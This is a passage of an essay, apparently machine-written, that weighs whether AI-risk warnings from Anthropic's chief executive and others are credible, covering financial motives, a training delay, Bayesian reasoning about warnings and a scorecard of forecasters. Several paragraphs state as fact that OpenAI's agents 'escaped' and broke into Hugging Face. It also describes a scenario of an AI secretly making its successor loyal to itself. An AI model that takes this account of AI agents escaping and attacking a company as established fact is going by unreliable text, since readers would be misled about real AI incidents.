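Warnings can also lead to rules that favour large companies. If every developer had to spend $50 million a year on testing and security, Anthropic would pay about 0.06% of its October run rate, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million would pay half its revenue. The investment firm a16z published an essay calling AI alarm a moral panic. It compared the supporters of that alarm to the Baptists who backed Prohibition for moral reasons and the bootleggers who backed it for profit. a16z has a financial interest too, because it invests in the start-ups that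 would have to pay.

The day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, led the release of *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, of using "safety branding" to court investors, of weakening its safety pledges and of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86*, the center's own newsletter, that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November.

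The organisation that published the statement thinks the danger is real. In 2023 it published the *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which said that reducing that risk should be a global priority. Amodei and Altman both signed it. Signatories of the new statement can agree that Anthropic's branding is self-serving while disagreeing about the danger. Nate Soares, for example, expects superintelligence to kill everyone unless people stop building it, but Marcus does not. Some signatories also have interests of their own. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked, and Guillaume Verdon and Igor Babuschkin run AI companies.

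Stephen Messer, who co-founded the sales-software company Collective[i], thinks many people who warn about AI need it to be dangerous because the danger makes them important. In *The death of humanity* (2026), he says they first predicted mass unemployment, then switched to extinction in late 2023 when the jobs didn't disappear. But the extinction statement came out in May 2023, months before the supposed switch, and Amodei co-wrote a paper on AI accidents in 2016, years before Anthropic existed. The share sale may have influenced when and how loudly Amodei spoke, but it can't have created the concern.

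Anthropic also had reasons not to raise alarm. Ortutay lists a possible regulatory crackdown and growing public hostility to AI among investors' worries before the sale, and warnings from the company's own chief executive could worsen both. Anthropic's public risk report in August played down its acceleration, which a company interested only in sounding powerful would have emphasised. But admitting to acceleration by a factor of 2 would have brought Anthropic to its own safety threshold, so it had a reason to keep the public figure low.

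### Who warned without shares to sell?

Some people gave up or risked money to speak out. Coxon left Anthropic shortly before some of his shares would have vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, was prepared to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth rather than promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI later dropped the condition. These choices are good evidence that both men meant what they said, though they could still be wrong. They are also a self-selected group, since employees who leave a laboratory unworried about AI rarely say so publicly.

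METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). But it needs the companies' goodwill to be invited back, and an organisation that tests for danger matters more if the danger is real. Messer's suspicion therefore applies to METR too.

METR's published results are the best evidence against the suspicion that it only wants to raise the alarm. Several of them make AI look less capable, such as the trial in which early AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. A group that wanted only to raise the alarm would have little reason to publish them.

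Hinton and other academics have less money at stake than a chief executive, although they too can gain attention from a dramatic forecast. The same is true of sceptics such as Ed Zitron. *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a Wired profile that mentions his podcast, a book due next year and more than 80,000 newsletter subscribers.

### How much should a motive count?

A warning is evidence of danger only if the person would be less likely to give it if there were no danger. Suppose you think a danger has a 20% chance of being real, and then someone warns you about it. The table uses invented figures for three kinds of people who might give that warning.

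| Who warns | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance of warning if it isn't | Your estimate after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful outsider | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Executive with shares to sell | 90% | 75% | 23% |
| Someone who always warns | 100% | 100% | 20% |

The executive's warning should barely raise your estimate of the danger, and the last person's should not raise it at all, but neither should lower it. People who dismiss a risk because an interested party mentioned it make this mistake. Hamilton Nolan, in *Minimum Standards for Taking AI Seriously*, accuses Amodei's company of stealing a book of his to train its models, yet treats that grievance as separate from what we should fear from AI. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it. We should*, argue that the danger is real even if AI bosses are trying to fool everyone about it.

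Many warnings can also be weaker evidence than they seem. By the latest count, 1,386 employees of frontier companies have signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They have seen models that outsiders have not, but they share employers, colleagues and much of the same evidence, so if that evidence is misleading, hundreds of them could be wrong at once.

Motive matters less for measurements that outsiders can repeat. Anyone with the money can give a public model the same tasks and count its successes, whether or not Amodei owns shares. Motive is a bigger concern with Anthropic's internal data, because it could affect which evidence the company publishes.

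### What did the training delay cost?

A sacrifice can be better evidence of belief than words, if someone who didn't believe the warning would have been unlikely to make it. Anthropic announced its clearest example on 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading. It had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls this "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, six weeks would be half its lead.

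The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though it suspects that its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). By that estimate, Anthropic makes up more than nine-tenths of the lost time. Its research continues during the delay, so the January run can start with better methods than a November run would have had.

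Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things. A delay can reduce Anthropic's lead over competitors without postponing dangerous AI by much. It is some evidence of sincerity, but it does little for safety.

Investors don't seem to have considered the delay expensive. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence about the long-run cost, but it doesn't suggest that Anthropic made a major sacrifice.

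A less publicised step could achieve more. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build later ones. Lifland's group estimates that keeping this up throughout the automation of AI research would delay full automation by about two weeks, and AI able to do nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which the group estimates would delay full automation by about two months and the office-work milestone by three and a half to five months.

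Other actions have been harder for outsiders to assess. Altman said the Hugging Face break-in forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios. Anthropic had also slowed down temporarily before September. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step, but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. A company would give much stronger evidence that it meant to slow down if it let outsiders confirm how much it had slowed and for how long.

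Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted an earlier Anthropic proposal for a coordinated slowdown. He told Scientific American, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, that he thought Amodei wanted to keep going "full speed ahead". Amodei has always been open about wanting to keep building, and he calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because it could let authoritarian states take the lead. But people who believe in the danger disagree about how much companies should slow down. Lifland's group, unlike Amodei, wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international agreement.

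### Do the warnings distract from present harms?

Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, made the distraction charge in March 2023, when she, Bender and two other researchers replied to an open letter that asked laboratories to pause training their strongest models for six months. They argued that the letter focused on imagined future minds and ignored what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data and filling the internet with synthetic media. They also objected that talk of powerful machines hides the people responsible for deploying them.

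That last point applies to the Hugging Face case, where saying "the AI escaped" leaves out that OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks and restarted the experiment three days after an earlier warning. But the incident also makes present and future harm harder to separate, because a real company had to deal with the intrusion.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about it, but no less worried about bias, misinformation or other immediate harms. Throughout, they worried more about the immediate harms than about existential risk.

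The study is good evidence against the charge as it applies to public opinion. It can't show what happens in a parliament with time for only one AI bill, or in a foundation with a fixed budget, where money for one problem leaves less for another. But some measures, such as outside testing and a duty to report incidents, help with both, because they would also expose discrimination and careless deployment.

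### Whose predictions came true?

Predictions of a plateau have a poor record, though some had a real basis. John Battelle, a journalist and entrepreneur, predicted that AI's rise would pause in 2024. In *Looking Back at 2024* (2024), he judged this mostly correct, citing headlines that the AI revolution was "losing steam" and that OpenAI's next big model was late and extremely expensive.

Pretraining at OpenAI had indeed stalled, as the loss figures it published two years later confirm. But that was also the year reasoning models made scores on Epoch's index rise faster. The headlines presented a problem with one method as a problem with the whole field. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, said in December 2024 that the supply of training data had peaked. In 2026, he signed the employees' statement with a comment about "the coming intelligence explosion".

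| Forecaster | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, 2021 | Agents browse the web by 2026, and hundreds of millions of people use chatbots | Right |
| John Battelle, December 2023 | AI's rise pauses in 2024 | Right about OpenAI's pretraining, wrong about capabilities |
| Ed Zitron, 2024 | Generative AI has peaked | Wrong |
| Elon Musk, April 2024 | AI is probably smarter than any one person by about the end of 2025 | Wrong |
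| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code within three to six months | Too early |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Dated milestones on the way to superintelligence | Behind on most measures, perhaps ahead on one |
| Ryan Greenblatt, for 2026 | AI speeds up AI progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times | Probably too low |

The executives were too optimistic about speed. Amodei's forecast may have held for some teams at Anthropic by autumn 2025, but not for programmers in general. In May 2025 he also forecast that unemployment could reach 10 to 20% within one to five years. That forecast has until 2030, but there is little sign of it so far. US unemployment was 4.3 to 4.5% through most of 2026, according to Messer's figures.

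Independent forecasters who worry about AI have missed in both directions. Greenblatt expected a smaller speed-up than METR's central figures imply, and Mowshowitz says the result also surprised METR's staff. Cotra's January forecast for time horizons was also too low. If a wish to alarm people were driving these forecasts, most of the errors should have overestimated the pace of progress.

Kokotajlo's group has also moved its forecasts both later and earlier. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027, they considered that the most likely year, but their median dates were later. They moved their dates back in 2025. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. Changing a forecast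 when evidence arrives is reasonable, but swings this large within a year are a reason not to rely heavily on the latest date.

### Is Bregman's scorecard fair?

The historian Rutger Bregman used to side with the sceptics. In November he concluded that they had been wrong "again and again" for a decade, while the people predicting catastrophe had been right. Zitron is an example of a sceptic, and Kokotajlo is an example of someone predicting catastrophe.

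Zitron's record is as bad as Bregman makes it sound. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, the engineer Dan Luu checked 26 predictions and found that all but one were wrong. In a November 2024 talk that Luu examines, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue grew by 22% the next year and by 30% in the first half of 2026. The predictions weren't independent, though, because many followed from the single belief that AI was useless and the money would soon run out.

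Zitron is also a convenient opponent. Heer (2026), in *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?*, complains that the media keep choosing him when "far more qualified, sober, and accurate" critics exist. Marcus, for instance, predicted in March 2024 that the year would bring several models about as good as GPT-4, no massive advance and no reliable fix for made-up answers. This was a fair description of 2024, apart from the first reasoning models that September.

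Picking out the successful forecasters afterwards causes the opposite problem, because luck can look like skill. If 64 people each answered six yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, on average one of them would get all six right. Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast was so detailed that luck is an unlikely explanation for its accuracy, but it doesn't show that everyone who feared AI predicted well. Luu reviewed well-known futurists in 2022 and found that they, too, were generally wrong.

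Bregman claims that the world is "five months ahead" of *AI 2027*. Lifland and colleagues, the source of that figure, apply it only to how much AI is speeding up AI progress, and only if METR's estimate is right. Bregman leaves out two estimates that progress was slower than the scenario predicted. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions with events and found progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. A preliminary update put it at about 75% by July.

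At 65% of the scenario's pace, the leap from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 rather than within 2027. At 75%, the same calculation gives roughly August 2027 to December 2028. Both ranges are alarmingly soon, though later than the scenario's. The scenario's most frightening events include an AI secretly making its successor loyal to itself and later killing most people with biological weapons. These events are not due yet, so a good record of predictions about chatbots and agents is only indirect evidence about them.

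A fairer scorecard would use probability forecasts, with the questions and forecasters chosen in advance. The Brier score, a common method, squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, so a lower score is better. In METR's 2025 survey, superforecasters gave an 8% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and AI experts gave a 20% chance. If it is, the superforecasters will score 0.85 and the experts 0.64; if it isn't, the superforecasters will score 0.01 and the experts 0.04.
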